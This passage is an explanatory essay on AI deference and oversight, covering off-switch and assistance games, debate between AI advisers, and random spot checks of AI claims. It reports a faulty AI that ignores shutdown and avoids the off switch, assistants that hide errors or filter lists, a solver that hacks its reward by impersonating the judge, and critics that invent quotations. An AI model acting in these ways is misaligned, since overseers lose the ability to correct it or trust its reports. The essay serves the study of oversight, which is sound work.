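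Restricting the AI's information to make it more deferential can backfire too, making it defer less often. In another example, an AI can fix all the bugs in a programmer's code. Novices gain 2, 3 or 4 if they have few, some or many bugs, while experts get −4, −1 or +2. An AI that can tell these levels apart goes ahead without asking only when there are many bugs, since everyone then gains. If it cannot tell "some" from "many", its best policy is to go ahead in both cases, even though experts with some bugs lose 1.

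Improving communication can also make an AI wait less or more. Garber and colleagues prove that adding one message to an AI's limited vocabulary can turn an AI that always waits into one that hardly ever does. Once the vocabulary is large enough to report everything, the AI can go back to always waiting.

We can understand these reversals by treating waiting as a signal. If the AI asks only when it has modern code, the user can infer from the question that the code is modern, but the user learns nothing from the question if the AI asks every time. An AI that can only act or ask can therefore convey only one bit of information, and it may do best to save the question for a few cases. When either party learns more, or the AI can send another kind of message, the most useful set of cases to single out may change, and the new set can be smaller.

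The signal is only part of the explanation. In the first file example, users give the same answers whether or not they infer anything from the question. Garber and colleagues also analyse a human who never draws such inferences and find that better information can still lead to fewer questions. With this human, extra information can lower the payoff, which never happens when both parties play optimally. It is still unclear how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

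### When a question has to count as a warning

In the warehouse, the accident happens because the operator infers nothing from the robot's question. The broken bracket makes the retrieval worth −840 instead of +430, but an operator who sees only a 30% chance of damage still values it at +49. Tong lets the robot either fetch the item or ask first, a choice taken from *The Oversight Game* (2025), which models when to use limited human oversight. Asking reduces the value by 100, for example because of lost time.

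An operator who sees the question as routine will tell the robot to go ahead, because +49 is better than the 0 from stopping. They would stop it only if they put the chance of damage above

430/(430 + 840) ≈ 0.34.

Asking would then add a loss of 100 without preventing the loss of 840, so a robot that foresees the answer does better not to ask. The stack still falls, even though the robot knows about the danger, the operator could prevent the accident, and both want to avoid it.

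Now suppose they have agreed that the robot asks only when it has found damage. The question raises the operator's estimate from 30% to certainty, and the operator stops the retrieval. The robot is not sure what the operator values, however. In Tong's example, it gives a 50% chance to this operator's values and a 50% chance to those of someone who would accept the retrieval even from a damaged rack. Asking about a damaged rack therefore gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. Since 30% of racks are damaged, the expected gain over never asking is

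0.3 × 320 = 96.

With this agreement, asking is worthwhile if the robot assigns at least a 12% probability (100/840) to the operator minding the damage. The operator's earlier estimate of 30% no longer affects whether the robot should ask about a damaged rack, only how often it faces that choice.

The agreement works because the robot asks rarely. If it also asked about 20% of sound racks, the expected gain would fall from 96 to about 52, because each of these questions would lose 100 and, half the time, also a retrieval worth 430. The gain would disappear if the robot asked about 44% of sound racks.

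Without an agreement, the operator can still learn from experience. A retrieval from a damaged rack drops the item or topples the stack nine times in ten, and neither ever happens with a sound rack. One accident therefore teaches the operator about the danger, but someone has to clear the aisle. The robot could also ask when it expects the operator to ignore the question, so that the operator takes its next question about the same rack seriously. Tong shows that this can be better than never asking. If the next round counts for 90% as much as the present one, the robot needs to believe there is about a 13% chance, instead of 12%, that the operator minds the damage.

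The robot fails partly because its options are limited. Tong's robot can only fetch or ask, whereas the robot in the off-switch game can also switch itself off. With that option, the warehouse robot could leave the item on the shelf whenever a question would be useless. It would sometimes disappoint an operator who would have accepted the risk, but an item left on a shelf is much easier to fix than a collapsed stack.

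### When a helpful assistant narrows what people see

Even an AI that shares a person's goals may have a reason to hide things from them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies this possibility. An AI interferes with observations if it chooses an action that leaves the human less informed when another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate payoff. One view leaves the human less informed than another if someone could produce it from the fuller view by deleting details or adding noise, without knowing anything else about the world.

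In one example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, software for running computations on graphics chips. Only some versions work with the user's other software, and the AI knows which but has no way to tell the user. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. If only one of four versions is compatible, this raises the success rate of a user who picks at random from 25% to 100%. It works even if the user doesn't know that the AI has changed the list.

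Whether this counts as hiding information depends on what the user knows about the AI. A user who knows that the AI removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal policy always avoids interference in this wider sense, where the human knows the AI's whole policy, not just its latest action. They also show that such a human can still form calibrated, though perhaps less certain, beliefs about the world.

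The incentive to shorten the list disappears if the AI has no private information, or if it can freely tell the user everything it knows. For example, an AI without private information might install software on a machine where error messages are turned off. The installation works half the time, and running an experiment afterwards is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. The best policy is to turn the messages back on, so that the user runs the experiment only when it will succeed. An AI trained on human approval can instead have an incentive to hide the errors.

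Free and complete communication is hard to achieve. Emmons and colleagues point out that reading messages takes time and effort, and that people and AIs will sometimes fail to understand each other. So they expect interference to matter in practice even when an AI can send text messages. If the AI's evidence is a pattern that no person can perceive, even a channel with unlimited capacity would not be enough to convey it.

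An assistant may also interfere to find out what the human wants. Suppose a user has a strong preference between two kinds of computer but is choosing between two machines of the same kind. The AI could mislabel one as the other kind, watch which one the user picks, and use that information when it later chooses for them. This incentive disappears if the user can state their preferences and the AI can tell the user what it knows.

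A third incentive comes from human error and can exist even when neither side has private information. A user has to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual page gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. In one version, a user with the manual picks the wrong setting 27% of the time when the right one is worth 1 and almost never when it is worth 7, for an average payoff of about 3.86. With the summary, the right setting is worth 4 on average and the user is wrong about 2% of the time. The average payoff is then about 3.93, so the assistant does slightly better by showing the summary. This result depends on the model of error, which Emmons and colleagues did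 not test on people.

They also simulated a choice among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two ratings, one that the human could see and one that only the AI might see. The AI could hide products but could not pass on its ratings. When it had no ratings of its own, every product it hid lowered the average payoff. The more ratings it could see, the more it helped to hide products, until it was removing too many that the human had good reason to want. When the human chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding four of the five, in effect making the choice itself.

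A user looking at a shortened list cannot tell whether the AI removed the incompatible versions or the ones that compete with its maker's products. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants should disclose when they have filtered something and let users override it. This is easy to do for a list of ten versions. It would help less with a summary of a million files, because the user could open the full record but could not read it all.

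### How far the results depend on their assumptions

These results assume that the AI and the human share a payoff, that the human is rational, that both know the structure of the game and, in most cases, that asking does not lower the payoff. Each assumption affects how much the AI defers.

It matters most that the AI actually shares the human's payoff. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers an AI whose designers meant it to do so but made a programming error. In one of the paper's games, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human values. In 10% of cases, a flipped sign makes the AI count the −50 as +54. It then takes the risky action whatever the human tells it, and ignores an order to shut down, because it calculates that the human is mistaken. The human loses 50 in 5% of cases, which makes the game's expected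 payoff negative.

Uncertainty about human values does not help here, because the error is in how the AI interprets the evidence about those values. If the designers hard-code the AI to obey the shutdown order whatever it calculates, the human can secure an expected payoff of 0.9. Even then, the AI may avoid the situation in which the button works, if it can. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small, verified component rather than on all the AI's beliefs being correct.

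Human error weakens the case for waiting even when the human and the robot share the same payoff. In the example with +10 and −10, suppose the human makes the wrong choice in a fraction e of cases. Waiting is then worth 7 − 10e, which is better than acting only if e is below 30%. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, the human's error rate has to be below 1%. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should wait only if the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off.

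An AI can mistake a rational person who lacks the evidence for someone like this toddler. The user on version 1.0 who refuses legacy code makes a mistake, and an AI that records only people's decisions might conclude that they choose badly. But this user would choose correctly after hearing one word, while the toddler would not. If the AI confuses ignorance with poor judgement, it will stop asking people it should have informed.

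To fix this, designers need to balance the AI's uncertainty rather than maximize it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that an AI that is too certain has little reason to defer to people who make mistakes, and one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an AI is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its value more when it has more actions to choose from.

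The assumption of a known game matters in the warehouse example because the robot and the operator need a shared understanding of what a question means. The optimal policies in these models come in pairs, one for the human and one for the AI, and each is optimal only if the other party follows its own policy. A new operator who has not heard of the agreement about damaged racks will treat the robot's warning as a routine request.

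Asking usually has some downside, and even a small one matters when the AI is confident. A robot that is 70% sure gains 3 by waiting for a perfectly informed human, but one that is 99% sure gains only 0.1. If each question subtracts 0.2, the second robot would stop asking, although it would still be wrong 1% of the time.

The basic game also gives the AI no other way to learn what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference therefore depends on both the AI's calibration and where it can get information. An AI has less reason to wait for people's answers if it can predict them from past behaviour.

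### Why an optimal policy does not justify bypassing people

Garber and colleagues argue that people can have reason to object when an optimal policy includes acting without permission, because the shared payoff it maximises may not capture everything they care about. The payoff in a model is the function that comes closest to describing what the human acts to maximise, and people may also value things that such a function cannot express. Garber and colleagues leave it to designers to weigh payoff against deference for each use of an AI.

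A more basic difficulty is that the operator does not know whether the AI shares the payoff. In the file example, permission to run legacy code without asking raises the expected payoff by 0.75. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI is faulty and would use this permission to do damage that the user would otherwise have prevented. Damage of more than about 74, equivalent to roughly fifteen crashed computers, would outweigh the expected gain. An AI with access to a company's servers could easily do that much. The one-word message raises the expected payoff by more, from 1 to 2, without allowing the AI to act alone.

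Anthropic makes a similar argument in its published guidance for the AI model Claude. People cannot yet verify whether an AI's values and judgement are good enough to trust. If they are, Anthropic expects to lose very little by having the AI accept human control, and if they are not, that control can prevent a disaster. Anthropic asks Claude to raise concerns or decline a task rather than take drastic action on its own. But how much is lost depends on the evidence people lack. A robot that defers without mentioning the bracket loses 840, while one that reports it or declines the retrieval avoids the accident and still respects the operator's control.

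*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds the priority of human control into the AI's goals. The AI ranks waiting for the human first, followed by keeping the off switch working, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects. Success at the task comes last, with so little weight that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure on the others. Nayebi proves that in the one-round game this AI always waits, whatever each side knows and even if the human makes mistakes. In the file example without messages, it would therefore get a payoff of 1 instead of 7/4.

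Waiting does not guarantee a good result. Nayebi proves that an AI can accept human control and still do harm on average, or resist control and do good. His design avoids harm on average if two conditions hold. Switching the AI off must do no harm on average, and the human must always stop an action that looks worse than stopping, given what they have seen and heard. The warehouse operator meets the second condition by approving a retrieval with an expected value of +49, but 30% of the racks are still damaged.

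If asking carried no penalty and the robot also reported what it had found, the operator would stop every retrieval from a damaged rack, and the average would rise from 49 to 0.7 × 430 = 301. Nayebi's AI would have a reason to make that report, because reporting improves the task's result without breaking any higher rule. The operator also has to understand the report and have reason to believe it, which is harder when they cannot see the bracket.

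## Debate over evidence the judge cannot read

An operator has more reason to believe a report about evidence they cannot see if a second AI has seen the same evidence and would gain by exposing a false report. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed such an arrangement, called debate, in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. The proposal rests on the hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute, so that an AI does best by telling the truth.

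For the old bridge, both AIs would read the full file of gauge readings and inspection notes, which the operator has no time to study. One argues that the risk of a collapse this week is above 5%, and the other that it is below. Each can support its case with short quotations from the file. A program checks each quotation against the file and marks the ones that match. The AIs answer each other for a few rounds, and then the operator decides.

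The program stops a debater from inventing a reading, but it cannot check whether a real reading matters, so the opponent has to do that. If one AI quotes an alarming figure from March, the other can quote the April note in which a technician reported that the gauge was faulty. A single adviser could withhold the records that count against closure. In a debate, the operator does not need to know what those records contain, because the opponent has read them too.

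### What a single adviser can leave out

The clearest evidence that an opponent helps comes from an early experiment in which people played every role. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had two answers, one of them correct. Only the debaters, most of them students on New York University's debate team, could read the story. In each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software highlighted as genuine. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue the debate.

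The judges' scores rewarded honest probabilities and short debates. A judge who gave the correct answer a probability p, after extending the debate t times, scored

log₂(p) − 0.05t.

A judge who says 50% at the start scores −1. Before the deduction for length, a judge who is 80% sure can expect −0.72 by saying 80% and −1.34 by saying 99%. If another round would make the judge 90% sure, saying 90% then would raise the expected score from −0.72 by about 0.25, five times the deduction for that round.

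Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time and allowed the consultant twice as much text per turn as a debater. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. Their average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so the average judge in a consultancy would have scored higher by giving each answer a 50% chance at the start and ending the session there.

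The errors help explain the difference. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong judgment, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. Consultants revealed more of the story through quotations, an average of 5.8% compared with 3.5% in debates, but the judge had no way of knowing which passage was missing.

Debates went wrong for other reasons. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before either side could reply. Requiring a second round would prevent judges from stopping that early. Debate's ten-point advantage is only just statistically significant, and Michael and colleagues began the consultancies months after the debates, with a somewhat different group of people. The pattern of errors is therefore better evidence for debate than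 the difference in accuracy alone.

The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the experts, with judges reaching 78% accuracy in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when an AI consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the correct one. Models now argue far better than GPT-4 did in 2023, so this result is weak evidence of how debate between them would go.

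### Debate between language models

A year later, debate between AIs did help. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of story questions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the expert. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers kept the one a second model rated most persuasive. A program marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified ones. They capped every transcript at 900 words so that debate had no advantage in length.

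They also measured how well judges did with no expert at all, and compared this with the accuracy of judges who could read the story:

| What the judge had | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | 89% or more | about 92% |

The human judges came close to the accuracy that the makers of the question set reported for people who had read the story. The AI judge was much less accurate than when it could read the text itself. The human judges could also tell, to some extent, when they were likely to be wrong. When Khan and colleagues set aside human judgments made with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on those was 94%. An operator could use a debate in the same way, acting on clear results and sending an engineer to the bridge after unclear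 ones.

Khan and colleagues then tested the arguments and the quotations separately. AI judges did worse when they saw arguments without quotations, because an expert defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. They did best with quotations alone. Much of the benefit of debate therefore comes from the evidence the debaters select, and the arguments around it give the dishonest debater a chance to explain that evidence away. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because people find a list of quotations hard to follow.

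Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did, because persuasive skill helped consultants most when they were wrong. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, also found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgments in debates over hidden passages. They repeatedly selected and rewrote the instructions that won the most debates, and in one test the winning instructions also led to the most accurate judgments. But in the last two rounds of one 20-round run, instructions based on deception overtook those based on rational argument, so further selection for winning may not keep favouring the truth.

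### How much depends on the missing text

In all these experiments the judge lacked a text that the debaters had. Debate could have helped just by revealing parts of that text, without making the judge better at weighing arguments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using AI debaters and AI judges on nine sets of questions. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. The others, which included mathematics, logic and general knowledge, gave the judge and the debaters the same information.

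When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest was more accurate with debate than when answering alone. When nothing was hidden, debate helped weaker judges slightly or not at all. Debate beat consultancy in both cases, but consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant's answer is assigned at random. Every judge did best when it could read the article, so debate is a poor substitute for looking at the evidence when an operator has the time and permission to do so.

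A more capable judge does not make up for missing evidence either. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a leading AI model without access to an answer's source was worse at finding the answer's errors than a mid-range model with access. The errors contradicted the source but not the rest of the answer, so nothing in the answer's text revealed them.

In practice, an adviser picks the answer it thinks is right, so Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the AI defended its own choice. On the hidden-article questions, this choice was correct 88% of the time. Judges agreed with the AI less often in debate than in consultancy, so they caught many more of its mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers. Consultancy still led to more accurate judgments overall on these questions because the AI made so few mistakes.

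Whether debate or consultancy is better for an operator depends partly on how often the adviser is right. Suppose, for illustration, that the operator accepts 95% of correct recommendations and rejects 20% of wrong ones in consultancy, compared with 90% and 50% in debate. If the adviser is right 88% of the time, the operator decides correctly in 86.0% of consultancies and 85.2% of debates. If the adviser is right 70% of the time, the operator decides correctly in 72.5% of consultancies and 78% of debates. Even with a very accurate adviser, debate is the better choice if following a wrong recommendation does much more damage than rejecting a correct one.

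Later work suggests that debate can help people even when no text is hidden from them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 human judges in total, who knew little about the topics, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half of the judges started with a false general belief, for instance that such aircraft had never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides.

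Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate on the question they had to answer. Among judges who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change that could easily be chance. The consultancy group started ten points higher, so the two groups ended only about nine points apart. The debate group's final accuracy was also not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

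Weaker AI judges gained much less. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this may have been chance, and none of the three small open models improved significantly. Some of the AI judges already knew most of the answers, so they had little room to improve. Even so, an organisation that wants to replace its human judges with a cheaper model cannot assume that the human results will apply to the model.

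### Using debate to train the debaters

The original proposal was to train AIs on the judge's verdicts, but the experiments above used models without this training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way on mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The model wrote solutions, and a weaker model judged whether the final answers were correct. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, whose reward rose as the solver's fell.

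Without the critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. Before a third of the training was over, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the answer key. Debate thus recovered

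(74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. Two percentage points is a small gain, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training went on. This matters more where there is no answer key, because nobody would then know when to stop.

Kenton and colleagues also had to limit the critic to 150 words, because in early runs it won almost every debate by writing at great length. When they deliberately weakened the judge, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution, which a quotation check like the one in the story experiments would have caught. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will learn to fool the judge unless something restricts them. They contrast their result with a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy also rose but the critic learned to win with false criticisms.

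The judge in this experiment could see the whole problem, so the result does not show that debate training works with hidden evidence. The experiment also used mathematics problems, whose answers a computer can check, and most of an operator's decisions cannot be checked that way.

### True quotations that serve another purpose

A debater can win with accurate quotations and still lead the judge to a conclusion that nobody has debated. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The AI that argues for "unsafe" is right and wins. But it picks evidence of damage that suggests neglected maintenance, and the judge forms a view about who is to blame. The opponent has no reason to object, since the cause of the damage doesn't affect who wins.

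Holland and colleagues prove a version of this in a mathematical model. One debater reports a long series of probabilities, and the opponent may challenge any of them. The verifier estimates the challenged figure from samples. Because samples vary, the verifier has to tolerate small discrepancies, which lets the debater shift every report slightly up or down depending on some fact outside the question. This hardly changes the debater's chance of winning, but the reports together can reveal more about that fact as the debate goes on.

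A partial remedy is to let the opponent also challenge the average of many reports. Suppose the verifier tolerates an error of up to 4 percentage points in a single report. A debater could then shift every report by 2 points in the same direction without being caught. Over 100 reports, random errors mostly cancel out, so the tolerance for the average can be ten times smaller, at 0.4 points, and the 2-point shift exceeds it. This takes more work, because the verifier must check every report in the series.

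The proof measures how much the transcript reveals about the other matter. What it reveals may well be true and useful, so the proof does not show that judges would be misled. The remedy is also narrower than the problem, because each probability can be compared with a correct value, but there is no correct choice of which true sentences to quote. For the bridge, a simpler precaution is to hold a separate debate about maintenance before anyone acts on that impression, which would give the opponent a reason to quote the repair records.

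### Judges who respond to style

Debate also fails if the judge is swayed by things that have no bearing on which side is right. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 369 people who judged AI debates about detective stories they had not read. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to make them longer, add jargon, add a logical fallacy, or emphasise information introduced early on. These changes moved judgments towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so an average debater's tricks might have less effect, though a debater trained to win might find more effective ones.

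Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the correct answer spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the gap, because the study used only four stories and kept the same order throughout each one. The two stories in which the correct side went first may have been easier.

Some of the remedies are simple. Khan and colleagues limited the length of arguments and had AI judges read each debate twice, with the sides swapped. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists that make judges assess the evidence and the logic before they decide. Among the judges who explained their decision, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. But the judges who focused on physical evidence may have been more careful to begin with, so it is unclear whether telling everyone to do so would help. In the detective debates,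 the researchers relied on instructions to keep the debaters to the facts. Highlighted quotations would at least show judges which parts of an argument are evidence and which are rhetoric.

### What both debaters miss

An opponent can only point out what it has noticed. The two debaters are often copies of one model, so they may overlook the same line in the file or misread it in the same way. They also depend on the same file, so an error in it can mislead both. If a gauge has been stuck since January, both debaters can quote its wrong readings, and the program will confirm that the quotes match the file.

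*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) shows how much depends on the critic's ability. The study paired stronger AI debaters with weaker AI judges on programming and logic problems, with nothing hidden from the judge. Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest a test to run before anyone relies on a debate. A road authority could take bridges that engineers have opened up since the AI made its recommendations, and check whether the critic spots the wrong recommendations more often than the authority's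 own staff do.

Two different models would be less likely to miss the same thing, though they may still share some errors if they were trained on similar data. A shared goal is harder to rule out. If both AIs want the bridge closed, the one arguing against closure could deliberately argue badly. Training each AI to win the debate discourages this. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver in their mathematics experiment to give wrong answers, it soon learned to ignore the instruction because it was rewarded for winning. But a critic told to mislead a weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training. The researchers call this a mild test, since an instruction is easier to override than a goal the model has learned.

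Debate also needs evidence that somebody can quote, so it can't work with a pattern in a scan that no person can perceive. It also needs two capable AIs with access to the file. An operator with only one AI adviser can instead check random parts of the adviser's evidence.

### What a factual debate leaves open

The researchers already knew the answer to every question in these experiments. An operator's question often has no such answer, because it depends on what the operator values. A debate over whether the risk to the bridge is nearer 8% or 2% can help the operator find the right figure, but they still have to judge for themselves how much worse a collapse would be than a week's closure.

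If the AIs debate whether to close the bridge, they mix facts and values again. An AI that has lost the argument about the gauges can still win by persuading the operator that a collapse would be far worse than they had thought. Sometimes this would be a fair point that the operator had overlooked. But Michael and colleagues warn that a debater could persuade a judge to frame the question in a way that leads to an answer against the judge's own interests. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones when the answer cannot be checked.

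The operator can reduce this risk by first stating how bad each outcome would be and having the AIs debate only the probability. When the question is unclear, Michael and colleagues suggest letting the debaters ask about the judge's situation and goals before committing to an answer. The operator must also decide which options the debate covers. If one AI has to argue for closing the bridge and the other for leaving it open, neither gains by mentioning a weight limit, even when that would be the best choice.

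## Spot checks, and proofs about confidential evidence

An operator with one AI adviser and a file too long to read can still test the advice by checking a few records at random. How strongly a clean sample supports the advice depends on how many records would be false if the advice were wrong. Random checks will soon find a false reading if there are a thousand among ten thousand, but they will probably miss it if there is only one.

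Computer scientists have studied this kind of checking, called interactive proofs, since the 1980s. A powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim, and a much weaker verifier tests it by asking questions that the prover cannot predict. In a standard illustration, someone wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. The friend holds the balls behind his back, secretly swaps them or leaves them alone, and shows them again. A prover who sees the colours can always tell whether the friend swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the prover would have to guess, and the chance of guessing right ten times in a row would be 1 in 1,024. Such a procedure is sound if it rarely accepts a false claim, and complete if it usually accepts a true one.

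The classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that makes no mistakes. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) replace that algorithm with a person who has limited time and sometimes gets a check wrong. The claim and the records it refers to stay fixed during the review. In each round, the person chooses something to check, the AI supplies the details, and the person compares them with the records. If any check fails, the review ends and the person rejects the claim. They also reject it if they run out of time before they have enough evidence, so a rejected claim may still be true.

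The person tracks the evidence from passed checks as a number that starts at 1. If a false claim would pass a check with probability at most q, passing that check multiplies the number by 1/q. If the person wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, they accept when the number reaches 1/0.05 = 20. When a false claim would pass each check half the time, every pass doubles the number, so five passes are enough to bring it above 20, to 32. Because the person sets the threshold in advance, a persuasive AI cannot talk them into stopping early.

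The 5% is the chance that the person accepts a claim if it is false. The share of accepted claims that are false can be higher, because it also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If nine in ten of the AI's claims were false and the person accepted every true one, up to 31% of the accepted claims could be false.

### How many checks are enough

Zhang and colleagues use the example of an AI that draws up a conference schedule and claims there are no conflicts. One speaker, Lee, gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. An organiser could find the overlap by asking about Lee and comparing two entries, but may not think to ask.

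Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists the J requirements that the schedule must meet. Each session must take place when its speakers and room are available, and overlapping sessions cannot share a speaker or a room. The organiser then draws one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and checks them against the original records. If the schedule breaks one requirement, each draw finds the violation with probability 1/J. The AI's answers cannot lower this probability, because the AI has no influence over the list, the draw or the records.

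With J = 10 and one conflict, a draw misses the conflict with probability 0.9, and n independent draws all miss it with probability 0.9ⁿ. Since

0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047,

the organiser needs 29 checks to bring the chance of missing the conflict below 5%.

There is no good reason to do this for ten requirements, because checking each one once takes only ten checks and shows whether any conflict exists. Independent draws waste effort on requirements the organiser has already checked. Even without repeats, nine draws miss a single conflict 10% of the time.

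Random checks save work when a false claim would fail many of the possible checks. Suppose an AI summarises 10,000 maintenance records for a bridge and misdescribes a tenth of them. Checking 29 records at random gives a more than 95% chance of finding an error, and the same would be true with a million records. If only one of the 10,000 records contradicts the summary, the operator would need about 30,000 independent draws for the same chance, three times the number of records. A small sample would probably miss a single April note that reports a faulty gauge, but an opponent in a debate could quote it.

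For some tasks, mathematicians have found checks that make even a single error easy to detect. Zhang and colleagues use one that Freivalds published in 1977. An AI claims that a matrix (a table of numbers) C is the product of matrices A and B. The reviewer tosses a coin for each column of C, adds up the columns that land heads, and works out from A and B what the sum should be. For matrices with 20 rows and columns, this takes about 15% of the arithmetic of the full product. If one entry of C is wrong, the sum is wrong whenever that entry's column is selected, which is half the time. Several wrong entries can cancel out for some selections, but the test still detects an error at least half the time. The chance that a wrong matrix passes five tests, each with new coin tosses, is at most 1/32, or about 3%.

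An operator's questions rarely have such a convenient structure. Zhang and colleagues assume a probability that a check will expose a false claim, and leave users of the method to justify that probability for their own task.

### Why more checking can reject true claims

A reviewer can misread two correct entries and reject a sound schedule. Every additional check creates another opportunity for this mistake. Errors also weaken the evidence, since a draw that hits the conflict is useless if the reviewer overlooks it. The formulas of Zhang and colleagues give these figures for a schedule with ten requirements and a 5% limit on accepting one that has a conflict:

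| Checks the reviewer carries out correctly | Passed checks needed | Minimum chance of accepting a sound schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 29 | 97% |
| 99% | 29 | 75% |
| 90% | 32 | 3% |

The last column assumes that the AI always cites the right records. Its figures are guaranteed minimums, because some mistakes do no harm. A reviewer who wants to be sure of accepting at least 95% of sound schedules can tolerate only about one mistake in 570 comparisons. An obvious remedy is to repeat a failed comparison before rejecting the schedule, but this changes the protocol, and the chance of dismissing a real conflict would have to be calculated separately.

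In a larger example from the paper, ten sessions produce 100 requirements, and the reviewer carries out 90% of checks correctly. Accepting the schedule takes 332 passed checks if every check is random. If the reviewer chooses only a fifth of the checks at random and bases the rest on the conversation, the number rises to 1,663. Following up suspicious entries may well find more conflicts in practice, but nobody can say with what probability, so the protocol gives those checks no extra credit. Zhang and colleagues suppose that the reviewer has time for 20 checks, so under these rules the reviewer would reject every schedule, including good ones.

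When each check is more informative, a range of review lengths is acceptable. In one example, a correctly performed check catches a false claim 80% of the time, and the reviewer is right about 98% of the time, a little less as they tire. Reviews of two to eleven checks then keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 10% and the chance of rejecting a true one below 20%. A single check lets too many false claims through, and twelve checks no longer guarantee that enough true claims are accepted.

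Splitting a review into small checks can also be better than one exhaustive check, if the small ones are easy enough. Zhang and colleagues compare a person who multiplies two tables in full with one who spends the same total effort on five of Freivalds' tests. With the error rates they assume, the full multiplication accepts a wrong table up to 6.2% of the time, and the five tests up to 3.3%. The five tests do slightly worse on correct tables, where they are guaranteed to accept at least 91%, compared with 94% for the full multiplication. But if the full multiplication were half as taxing as they assume, it would meet both error targets too.

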